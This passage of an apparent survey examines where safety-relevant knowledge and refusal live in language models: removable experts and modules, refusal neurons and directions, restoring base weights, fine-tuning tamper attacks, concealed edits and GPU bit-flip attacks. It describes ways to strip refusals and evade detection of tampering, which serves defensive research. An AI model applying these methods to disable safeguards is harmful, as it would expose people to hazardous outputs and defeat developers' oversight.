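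5. **Fine-tune the whole model and cut again.** The developer puts the new experts back, trains the model to follow instructions, and removes them once more before release.

The main penalty in the third stage is

penalty = λ_h × max(0, τ_h − z) on hazardous text, and λ_s × max(0, z − τ_s) on general text

where z is the new experts' average share of the router's weighting. For biology in Qwen3.5, τ_h was 0.75 and λ_h was 6. A share of 0.60 on hazardous text therefore costs 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and the penalty disappears once the share reaches 0.75. On general text the penalty starts above a share of 0.02. Across the three models, this training raised the new experts' share on biology text from between 17% and 27% to between 65% and 76%.

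The first stage is a simple form of localization. Jin and colleagues tested the method without some of the masking or the router penalties, but they did not try copying random experts, so it isn't clear how much the choice of experts matters. They did show that the new experts had specialized. In Intern-S2, removing them cut the WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%.

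However, removing experts contributed less to the effect than the RMU cleanup did. Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on WMDP biology before REX. Removing the new experts lowered the score to 62.9%, and the cleanup lowered it further to 32.4%. Applying the same cleanup to the original model, without moving anything, gave a score of 41.6%. REX therefore still relies heavily on suppression, which it was meant to replace.

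The team compared REX with nine unlearning methods on biology and cybersecurity in all three models, for six settings in total. Some of the nine severely damaged the model's general abilities. Compared with the rest, REX had the lowest or tied for the lowest WMDP score in three settings, and scored at most five points above the best method in the other three.

REX often reduced general ability more than RMU did. With REX, Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from the original model's 82.4% to 77.2%, while standard RMU left it at 82.4%. The change of less than three points given in the paper's abstract is between the model with the new experts and the model with them cut. Much of the loss from the original model was in neighbouring subjects. The score on biology and health questions fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and the score on everything else fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity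 from Gemma 4 also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

### How much of the removal lasts

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material taken out. They measure how much of a removal survives as

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

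For biology in Qwen3.5, REX keeps (83.2 − 42.8)/(83.2 − 32.4), or about 80%. RMU keeps (83.2 − 78.3)/(83.2 − 44.1), or about 13%.

| What the team fine-tuned | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX, whole model, cut afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% | 80% |
| REX, model already cut | 32.4% | 63.0% | 40% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 13% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 76.0% | 106% |

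The share of its removal that a method keeps means little by itself. NPO, another of the nine methods, kept all of its removal but had removed less than seven points.

The 80% figure describes what a developer can achieve before release. The new experts were in place to absorb hazardous knowledge during fine-tuning, and the team cut them out afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the closer comparison is the model that the team cut first and then fine-tuned. It kept about 40%, still three times RMU's share.

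The team fine-tuned on ordinary instructions rather than biology papers, so even this test wasn't an attack. Because REX uses RMU for its cleanup, fine-tuning on biology would probably undo that part of its removal quickly, as it does with RMU alone. Ordinary fine-tuning already seems to have undone the cleanup in two of the models, leaving only the effect of removing the experts. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it had scored after the experts were removed and before cleanup. Intern-S2 scored 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before cleanup. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this explanation so well, since it scored 55.7% after fine-tuning and 70.2% without cleanup.

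### The removed part as a target for theft

A developer can delete the part that holds the hazardous knowledge, but Jin and colleagues want to keep it so that vetted researchers can use the full model. If the part is kept, it is also valuable to people who have not been vetted.

In Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back raises the WMDP biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, with no further training and no change to any other weight. GRAM modules behave similarly. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by t, so each block computed core(h) + t × module(h). As t increased from 0 to 1, virology performance rose steadily to 98% of an ordinary model's, while general performance stayed the same.

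These measurements cover the developers' own use of the parts. No team simulated a theft or a break-in, so the comparison below of who could misuse the parts is partly inference.

If a developer releases a model without the removable part, someone who downloads it has to teach it the missing subject. With SGTM, this took 92 million tokens of biology in a small model. A localization tool should be of little help, since the weights that held most of the knowledge are gone. In an SGTM model, a block of zeros shows where they were but contains nothing to restore. A REX model leaves more for the tool to find, because some of the knowledge in the remaining weights is only suppressed, but fine-tuning can probably recover that knowledge without the tool.

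**Hosted access.** The developer can instead keep all the weights private and switch the module on for approved users. Measured performance on the module's subject falls when the module is off, so a cleverly worded prompt should recover much less than it would from a model that merely refuses. When the module is on, safety depends on choosing the right users and protecting their accounts. An insider with write access is a greater worry here. In a GRAM model, restoring a capability could be as simple as changing one setting from 0 to 1. This wouldn't alter the weights, so colleagues who compared the model's files with earlier copies might not notice it.

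**Theft of the part.** A stolen part would be most useful if the rest of the model were public, because a thief could then combine the two and recover the capability without hazardous training data, a training run or skill in localization. The part is also small. One module in the largest GRAM model has 351 million weights, which take up about 0.7 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, compared with about 10 gigabytes for a model of five billion weights. REX adds eight experts to the 256 in each layer of Qwen3.5, about 3% of the new total.

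A removable part is nearly useless without the rest of the model. If the rest is private, a thief would need to steal both, and someone who can copy the whole model gains little from having its dangerous knowledge separated. Separation therefore adds most to the risk of theft when the developer publishes one portion of a model and withholds the other, as Jin and colleagues propose. Even then, the stolen part must be compatible with the thief's copy of the published portion. The REX measurements used experts and models from the same checkpoint, so it is uncertain how well the experts would work in a copy that someone had since fine-tuned.

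Making the removable part more useful to vetted users also makes it more useful to a thief. Standard SGTM produces a model that is poor at biology even with the part in place, so neither a thief nor a biosecurity laboratory would get much from it. Ordinary training could reach the same level with 85% less computing power, a compute penalty of 85%. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masking, the penalty with the part in place fell to 30%. With the part removed, the penalty was 88%, compared with 99% for the standard version, so the public model kept more biology.

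Data filtering avoids the problem because no weights ever hold what the model would have learned from the deleted texts. This is a strong reason to prefer filtering if a developer wants only a public model and has reliable labels. If the labels are poor, routing the knowledge into a removable part and then destroying that part may remove more of the knowledge than filtering would, provided that the developer also destroys the earlier checkpoints that contain it. A developer who wants to provide the knowledge to selected users has to store it somewhere. A separately trained model for those users is another large set of files to guard, and an adapter that adds the missing subject to a filtered model is itself a small removable part.

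## Disabling safety behaviour with small changes

A model that refuses hazardous requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them, so an attacker only has to stop the refusal, not teach the model the subject. How much of the model the attacker has to change depends on what safety training changed.

### What safety training adds

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of 18 models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, to separate recognising a harmful request from refusing it.

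To measure recognition, they trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using what each attention or MLP block adds to the model's activations. The probes already worked on the base models, and post-training brought no systematic improvement. To measure refusal, they converted the activations before and after each block into scores for the next word, and calculated

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

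A block's contribution is how much it changes this number. Suppose an MLP block raises it from −1 to 2 on a harmful request, and from −3 to −2.5 on a harmless one. The contributions are 3 and 0.5, so the block adds 2.5 more refusal evidence when the request is harmful. The total of this difference over all the MLP blocks grew after post-training in all 18 pairs. More of it also came from layers near the output. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive MLP contributions in the median base model and 64% in the median instruct model.

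So post-training seems mainly to connect a distinction the model already makes to a new response. That is a much smaller change than teaching the distinction, and it could plausibly depend on far fewer weights. Refusal is also concentrated in time. In six models that reason before they answer, the MLP blocks added little refusal evidence during the reasoning and a lot when the answer began.

Researchers disagree about whether safety training introduces refusal. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests. The team trained a mask to find the neurons responsible, which made up less than 1% of each model. The models never refused without these neurons, and refused every time when all the other MLP neurons were switched off.

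The second result is less impressive than it sounds. The test contained only harmful requests, so a fragment that refused every request would also have scored 100%. The search also rewarded the group for refusing and the rest of the model for complying, so the mask may have created part of this division.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The study compared the activation direction that separates refused requests from answered ones before and after post-training. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. That is about twice what chance might produce, so the base model had at most a faint precursor of the later refusal mechanism. By contrast, the directions that represent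 moral content had nearly settled by the end of pre-training, and post-training only rotated them.

These findings may be compatible, since a base model could have some way of refusing that post-training doesn't build on. Either way, a model can stop refusing without losing its understanding. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while performance on moral judgements hardly changed.

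### The search for safety weights

The best-known early evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in a small share of a model's weights comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for their importance to refusing requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary instructions. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with from zero to over 90%, with little effect on other abilities.

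Wei and colleagues found that freezing those weights during fine-tuning protected the models only against minor changes. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a map of the weights that refusal depends on doesn't show everything a developer has to protect.

Later studies have mostly supported the idea that small parts of a model can control refusal, but not that there is one correct set. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on a single checkpoint, the groups of neurons they found overlapped by only 26% on average. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used two attribution methods to choose rows of weights whose removal would make instruct models refuse more. The two sets of rows were largely different, but removing either one made the models refuse requests about hate and crime while still answering harmless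 ones. Removing the same number of random rows from the same layers did not have this effect, so the choice of rows mattered.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, they ran four published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten different sets of harmful requests. They couldn't reproduce the results of one method, which works on whole layers. For the other three, they measured overlap by dividing the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in any of them. Most results were between 0.28 and 0.72, but they dropped sharply when the team excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16. The team concludes that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably.

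This measure is very strict, however. Suppose each of ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 60 are common to all ten and 40 appear in no other region. Any two regions then overlap by 60/140, or 0.43, but the overlap of all ten is only 60/460, or 0.13. The scores before the exclusion are therefore compatible with a substantial common core. The scores after it are harder to attribute to the measure's strictness, and they suggest that much of the core is not specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) supports this, as it found that the parts of a model that most strongly influenced harmful behaviour also strongly influenced useful behaviour.

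Consistency is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Eswar and colleagues tested Wanda, a scoring method that relies on the sizes of weights and activations. It ranked rows almost identically whether it used eight text samples or 128, but it predicted very poorly which rows a model could lose without damage. Wanda also produced some of the most consistent safety regions in the ten-dataset comparison.

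Part of the confusion may come from treating refusal as one behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including some made on safety grounds and some made because the model lacks an ability. The sets had different directions in the activations, and removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. But pushing a model along any of these directions had a similar effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

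Another way to locate refusal is to copy weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with two pairs of models. In the larger test, they used 100 harmful requests that one model in a pair refused and the other didn't. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying layers 8 to 11, the best block of four, produced 13. The model with the copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen to test for excessive caution.

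The effects of the blocks were not additive. Six of the seven MLP blocks together gave 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced the number to 61.

Installing refusal therefore seems to involve much more of the model than disabling it does. In the earlier example of redundancy, the output was max(a, b), so stopping it meant silencing both a and b. Refusal may work more like min(a, b), where a is recognition of harm and b is the step that turns recognition into a refusal. Silencing either one would then disable refusal, which may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues provide some evidence for such a chain. Altering early attention blocks changed the model's tendency to refuse, and restoring the normal output of later MLP blocks undid much of the change.

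### Returning 1% of the weights to their base values

Arora and colleagues tested whether their method, Matryoshka Attribution, could separate refusal from everything else a model learns in post-training. They used it to rank the differences between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B by how much they contributed to refusal. They then returned the top 1% of the instruct model's weights to their base values.

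The table compares the result with two established ways of removing refusals without locating them first. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, and SORRY-Bench measures how often it complies with them. GSM8K tests school mathematics, while IFEval and MMLU, which appeared in earlier sections, test instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Weights changed | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
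|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | none | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Direct edit, no localization | 27.6% | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| Further training, no localization | 50.6% | 71.5 | 92.9 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 67.8 |
| Weaker attribution method | 1.0% | 59.5 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.0% | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |

Restoring 1% of the weights removed most refusals and left the other abilities nearly intact. This is a strong result for attribution because, without using any of the capability tests, the method found weights that matter for refusal and little else.

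This is weaker evidence that localization makes tampering more successful. Matryoshka Attribution had a large lead on StrongREJECT, but it had learned its ranking from other requests in that benchmark. The method based on further training had also learned from such requests, while the direct edit had not. On SORRY-Bench, which none of the three had used, the direct edit was only three points behind.

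The methods rank differently on the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Matryoshka Attribution scored 75.8 on StrongREJECT after restoring 2% of the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding the desired answers, scored 89.3 after changing 45% of them, and it also preserved the model's other abilities well. Arora and colleagues didn't report ordinary reinforcement learning for the 8B model, so that comparison lacks the method that did best on the 1B model.

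The clear and consistent difference is in how many weights each method changes. Even the least extensive alternative changed more than a quarter of the 8B model's weights. But 1% of the model's weights is still about 80 million, far more than someone could alter by flipping a few bits. Counting weights can also make a large change seem more complicated than it is, because one simple rule can alter billions of weights slightly.

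Weaker attribution caused much larger side effects. Expected Gradients, the weaker method in the table, estimates the same quantity as integrated gradients by sampling random points along the line. It also selected 1% of the weights, but changing them lowered the model's IFEval score from 74.7 to 47.5. In the 1B model, changing the weights it selected lowered the mathematics score from 29.5 to 10.5, while changing those selected by Matryoshka Attribution lowered it only to 28.5. Better attribution therefore helps someone make a small change without damaging the model, but if the number of changed weights doesn't matter, they can avoid most of the damage without any attribution, as with the direct edit.

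Arora and colleagues also looked at where the chosen weights were. In the 1B model, refusal was hardly localized, though slightly fewer of the weights were in the early layers. In the 8B model, the weights came disproportionately from the second quarter of the layers, which includes the four layers that Zong and colleagues found most effective. This may be consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that evidence of refusal appears mostly in the last quarter. They measured where refusal becomes visible in the model's choice of words, and a change in the middle of the network can easily affect the output of later layers.

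Refusal may not be unusual in this respect. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models on other narrow behaviours, such as British spelling or replying in capitals, and found that less than 1% of the resulting weight changes could reproduce the trained behaviour. Much of what fine-tuning teaches may be concentrated in a small share of the weight changes, whether or not it relates to safety.

### The risk of publishing both checkpoints

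Matryoshka Attribution needs the base model both to find these weights and to restore their old values. Arora and colleagues argue that releasing a base model without safeguards alongside a safety-trained version therefore creates a risk that neither checkpoint shows by itself.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues the opposite. Its experiments blended the base and instruct versions of two models in different proportions. Scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, stayed fairly flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper calls a public base model the "Safety Floor" and argues that any blend must be at least as safe as the base model, which people can already download.

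That argument works for knowledge, which the two checkpoints mostly share, but less well for the ability to act on a request. With a prompt that made it answer like an assistant, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.7 on StrongREJECT, while the instruct model with 1% of its weights restored scored 84.0. The prompted base model solved 4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79.5% for the altered instruct model, although the prompt may account for some of that gap. A combination of two checkpoints can be more useful for harmful purposes than either one, because it has the base model's tendency to comply and the instruct model's competence.

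Access to the base model may not add much risk, because the direct edit used only the instruct model and raised its SORRY-Bench score to 96.4. Withholding the base model would rule out the method that needs both checkpoints, but people could still remove the refusals. It would also hinder research, since Weng and colleagues needed 18 base models to show what post-training changes.

The risk also depends on the base model's knowledge. If a developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, restoring old weights may stop the model from refusing questions on the subject but can't add knowledge that neither checkpoint had.

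### A neuron that recognises harmful requests

Refusal can depend on less than 1% of a model. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026), a study from Apple, found individual neurons in seven models that refusal depended on.

A developer can also use such a neuron as a detector, by reading its activation on each request and raising an alarm if the value passes a threshold. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a question about a murder of crows, meaning a flock.

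The researchers compared a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard 3, a separate model of the same size that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The neuron scored 0.969 on AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Llama Guard scored 0.975, and guessing would give 0.5. Both classified 90.2% of the requests correctly, but they made different mistakes. For every 100 harmful requests in the test, the neuron caught 95 and raised about 17 false alarms, while Llama Guard caught 83 and raised four or five.

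The neuron's figures may slightly overstate its performance, because they use the threshold that worked best. Neurons in the other models did somewhat worse, with AUROC between 0.85 and 0.97. But the detector needs almost no extra compute, because the developer doesn't have to run a second model. The neuron is in layer 11 of 32, so its signal is available before the model has finished processing the request.

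The detector depends on the same neuron as the safeguard it is supposed to back up. If a cleverly worded request fails to activate that neuron, the model may answer the request and the detector may miss it. Llama Guard has its own weights, so its failures are less likely to coincide with the model's. Someone who downloads the model can also ignore the detector, so it is more useful to a company that hosts the model than to one that publishes it.

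Using more than one signal may help. Weng and colleagues measured how strongly a model's attention blocks recognise harm and how strongly its MLP blocks favour refusal, and used both measures to decide when to give the model a safety reminder. Across eight models, this led to fewer errors overall (harmful answers and needless refusals) than using either signal alone. Some successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) still produced weak signals on both measures.

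## When a located target helps an attacker

Refusal can depend on a very small part of a model, but finding that part doesn't help an attacker who could remove the refusals just as easily without knowing where it is. To measure how much a location helps, one would compare two attackers with the same access to the model, only one of whom knows where the capability is. Their access has to be the same because it determines what an attacker can do without knowing the location.

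Knowing a capability's location could change how often tampering succeeds, how much computing and data it needs, how badly it damages the model's other abilities, and how large a footprint it leaves. The table gives the likely effect on each for four kinds of attacker. "No evidence" marks effects that no study seems to have measured with access held fixed.

| Attacker | Success | Cost | Data | Damage to other abilities | Footprint |
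|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can retrain the whole model | Little room to improve | No evidence | No evidence | Little difference from good untargeted methods | Much smaller |
| Can run the model but not train it | Higher for simple edits to weights | No evidence | No evidence | Perhaps less, judging by defensive edits | No evidence |
| Passes on a model with a planted fact | Slightly higher in some models | No evidence for a single fact | No difference: one example either way | Less damage to similar facts | Smaller, but not always harder to notice |
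| Can corrupt only a few bits | Almost none without a location | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Fixed by the attacker's access |

Few studies compare located changes with random or whole-model changes of the same size. Nearly all of them are about removing knowledge from a model or improving it, not attacking it, so much of the table is inference from related experiments.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

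The best evidence on what this attacker can do without a location comes from TamperBench, a benchmark that Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Eight of the benchmark's nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data to imitate accidental tampering. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs. None of the nine attacks involves finding out which weights matter.

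TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results would exaggerate the danger. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack, and a model that damaged probably can't give anyone much useful help.

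Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, but ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so the choice among the three made little difference. In a smaller test, larger models resisted no better, and LoRA brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

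These scores put a ceiling on what a location could add to success:

largest possible uplift = 1 − best score without a location

For the models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defences, the best scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, so a located attack that worked perfectly would improve on them by 0.10 to 0.14. It could also reduce the damage only slightly, since these attacks already kept at least nine-tenths of the exam score. Unless somebody has published the location, the attacker has to find it first, and the search could easily use more computing power than the located attack saves.

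TamperBench measures only the loss of refusals, so this ceiling doesn't apply to planted facts. The situation seems similar for removed knowledge, since Che and colleagues could undo current unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

A located target may help an attacker more when the attacker has little harmful data and the model has a defence. Under a much weaker version of the LoRA attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with a carefully tuned defence called Booster. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same test scored at least 0.82. Knowing the target's location might help the weaker attacker close that gap, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test this.

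Experiments on unlearning and truthfulness give another reason to doubt that a location helps much once someone can train. Lee and colleagues found no significant advantage in changing the weights that stored their planted facts. They suspected that their training objectives did not exploit the location because they depended only on the model's answers, so they trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong tenth of the value vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the tenth that stored the facts. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found five attention heads that were each enough on their own to make their model truthful, but none had scored highly in the original search for truthfulness.

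Guo and colleagues found a benefit from targeting the layers that first retrieve a fact, which is evidence on the other side. They matched their located and random sets by number of weights.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding a fact shows where to intervene to remove it. They planted invented facts in known groups of weights, and a localization score identified the right group almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981). They then tried to remove 36 of the facts, but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17. Training a LoRA adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, so always choosing LoRA would have worked far better than using the localization score to decide where to intervene.

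Their alternative was to score each group of weights by what the planned update would do to it:

score = (predicted forgetting − largest predicted damage) / (general disturbance + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose changing one group gives a predicted forgetting of 0.8, damage of 0.2 and disturbance of 0.5, while changing another gives 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Ignoring ε, the scores are 1.2 and 0.6. The first group is the better place to intervene, even though changing the second has more effect on the target.

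When every method could use the same number of weights, this score, combined with an occasional check during training on whether to revise the choice, beat other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. The best weights also depended heavily on the training objective. The sets chosen for two closely related unlearning objectives had an overlap of only about 0.14, where 1 means identical. The weights a developer chooses in order to remove knowledge may therefore be a poor guide for someone who wants to restore it.

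Knowing the target's location makes the clearest difference to this attacker's footprint, as Arora and colleagues showed in their refusal comparison, but the footprint hardly matters to someone who alters a model for private use.

### Attackers who cannot train

Fine-tuning a model usually takes much more memory than running it, so some people can run a model but lack the memory to fine-tune it. They can still change its prompts, activations or weights.

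Changes to activations last only while the model is running. They leave the model file unchanged, so an attacker has to repeat the intervention every time the model runs. Changes to weights are part of the file, so anyone who receives a copy gets them too.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, evaluated this kind of tampering on three open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B was an ordinary model without special protection. SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct had safety built into its pretraining, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had a safeguard meant to destroy the model's abilities if someone fine-tuned it for harm. The researchers tried manipulating the prompts and, separately, removing refusal from the activations. Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning held up poorly, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses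 Without Fine-tuning* similarly reports that attacks without training succeeded against defended models 16% to 97% of the time, up from under 10%.

These results make a map of the weights less valuable even to an attacker with few resources. The attacker can manipulate a prompt without locating anything in the model. To remove refusal from the activations, the attacker must locate a direction that many neurons share, but doesn't have to know which weights produce it.

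A map of the weights is more useful to an attacker who wants a lasting change but can make only simple edits. Wang and Veitch found that editing located heads worked better than editing random ones when the edit was simple and fixed. They suggest that this comparison may have favoured the located heads, because the same activation statistics determined both where to edit and what edit to make. This wouldn't matter to an attacker as long as the chosen heads and the edit worked together.

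Some defensive work also suggests that targeted weight edits can outperform changes to activations. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tries to make models less willing to follow instructions to lie or to be sexist. It scores each weight by its size multiplied by how much its input changes between two contrasting instructions, then rescales the highest-scoring weights. The edit kept models honest more often than an intervention on one layer's activations did on most of the prompt formats that weren't used to build it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts changes in activations into edits to particular components. In most tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it achieved higher refusal rates than three methods that steer activations, with equal or better performance on other tasks. Edits that weaken honesty or refusals might have the same advantage, but these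 results don't establish that.

Even an accurate location may not give an attacker what they want. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, developed a way to find influential neurons without computing gradients. They slightly alter a prompt and calculate

importance = coupling × change in activation

where coupling is how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards refusal words. Switching off the 50 most important neurons, about 0.014% of the total, changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful requests. Yet the model gave harmful answers to only three of them, all with disclaimers. These neurons mostly controlled how the model phrased a refusal, not whether it refused. In Gemma, a similar intervention didn't even reduce the preference for refusal words. The researchers at Apple who found single neurons that refusal depended on got a very different result, so success depends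 on which neurons a method finds and in which model.

### Whether a small footprint hides a change

Someone who redistributes a model may want to conceal what they changed. Changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily make this easier, because the number of weights changed doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes. In the homework example, the brother could alter a few weights so that every answer comes out in capitals, and the first pupil would notice. If he instead fine-tuned the whole model to behave differently only when a question contains "marmalade", nearly every weight would change slightly, but pupils might never find out.

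Which kind of footprint matters depends on how people check the model. If they only ask it questions, they can notice only changes in behaviour. People with the original file can compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's entire contents and will almost certainly differ if even one bit has changed. A small footprint therefore doesn't help an insider hide a change from colleagues who compare checksums.

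When an attacker redistributes a model as an improved version, users expect it to differ from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so widespread changes aren't suspicious in themselves, and a change confined to one matrix might look stranger.

Edits can also leave traces that people can find without the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied models in which ROME had replaced a single fact. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column multiplied by one row, and some are much stronger than others. ROME adds one such pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the added pattern was nearly identical to the strongest pattern in the edited matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread across several of the strongest patterns.

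The team then trained part of each model to name the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without access to the question the attacker had targeted. This method was right for 96.5% of edits in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. But the team already knew which matrix to examine and had 600 similar edits for training. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have to find the matrix first and guess how the attacker had edited it. The main tests also covered only ROME and a close variant, so they can't show whether these methods leave more obvious traces than fine-tuning does.

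An edit can remain in a model's weights after its effect on behaviour has faded. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of instruct models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights to reduce refusal, then fine-tuned the models further without trying to reverse the edits. After training on example answers, the edits had lost 69% of their effect on average, but only 0.4% of the change to the weights had gone. Training with rewards removed 2% of the effect. A redistributor therefore can't be sure that an edit will keep working after somebody else adapts the model, and an edit that an inspector finds may no longer have its original effect.

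A located edit may still be more precise for planting a false fact, since ROME damaged similar facts in GPT-J much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Better fine-tuning could narrow that gap. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons put fine-tuning at a disadvantage by training on each fact until the model had learned it before moving on to the next. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does, worked much better. Their version handled 100,000 edits and worked on models of up to 72 billion weights, without sacrificing general abilities. It does use localization in a broad sense, because the team compared different parts of the network to decide which to train, but this general choice of where to edit doesn't require tracing each fact.

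### Attackers who can change only a few bits

Fine-tuning and the direct edit both change a great many weights, which is impossible for an attacker who can flip only a few bits.

Flipping bits at random is no substitute for knowing which bits to flip. Suppose a model has eight billion weights stored in 128 billion bits, and flipping any one of 1,000 particular bits would produce the effect the attacker wants. A random flip has a 1 in 128 million chance of hitting one of those bits, and 25 random flips have a chance of about 1 in 5 million. If five specific bits have to flip together, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets of five. Flips in the wrong place can also damage the model.

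In the laboratory, researchers have broken language models' refusals by flipping 5 to 25 bits. Random flips would almost never do this, so the attacker's success depends almost entirely on knowing which bits to target.

However, an ordinary attribution map isn't precise enough for this. The top 1% of weights in a model of this size still contains about 1.3 billion bits. Even if all 1,000 useful bits were among them, a random flip within that 1% would have only a 1 in 1.3 million chance of success. The attacker needs a search designed to find individual bits. Better rankings of neurons or layers might narrow that search but couldn't replace it.

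Outside the laboratory, the attacker also has to flip the chosen bits in a computer someone else controls. One way is Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some rows of memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring rows. It has long been a known problem in ordinary computer memory, and security researchers have now shown that it is a serious threat to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, two independent teams used it on two Nvidia cards to take control of the whole host computer. Their attacks worked only if a memory protection called IOMMU was off, as it is by default. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), a notice from a Thai cybersecurity agency, describes a later attack that works even with IOMMU on.

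These demonstrations make deliberate corruption of graphics memory more plausible, but they targeted the computer's security, not a model's weights. Flipping chosen bits in a model is harder in some ways, because the attacker has to know where the weights are stored in memory and be able to flip those exact bits. The attacks worked on GDDR memory, but the chips in large AI data centres mostly use a different type.

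The attacks on graphics cards might make a precise location unnecessary. GPUBreach corrupts the tables that control access to graphics memory, which lets the attacker read and write anywhere in it. The attacker could then overwrite the loaded weights with those of a model they had fine-tuned, rather than changing only a few bits.

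## Defences that spread, remove or check what has been located

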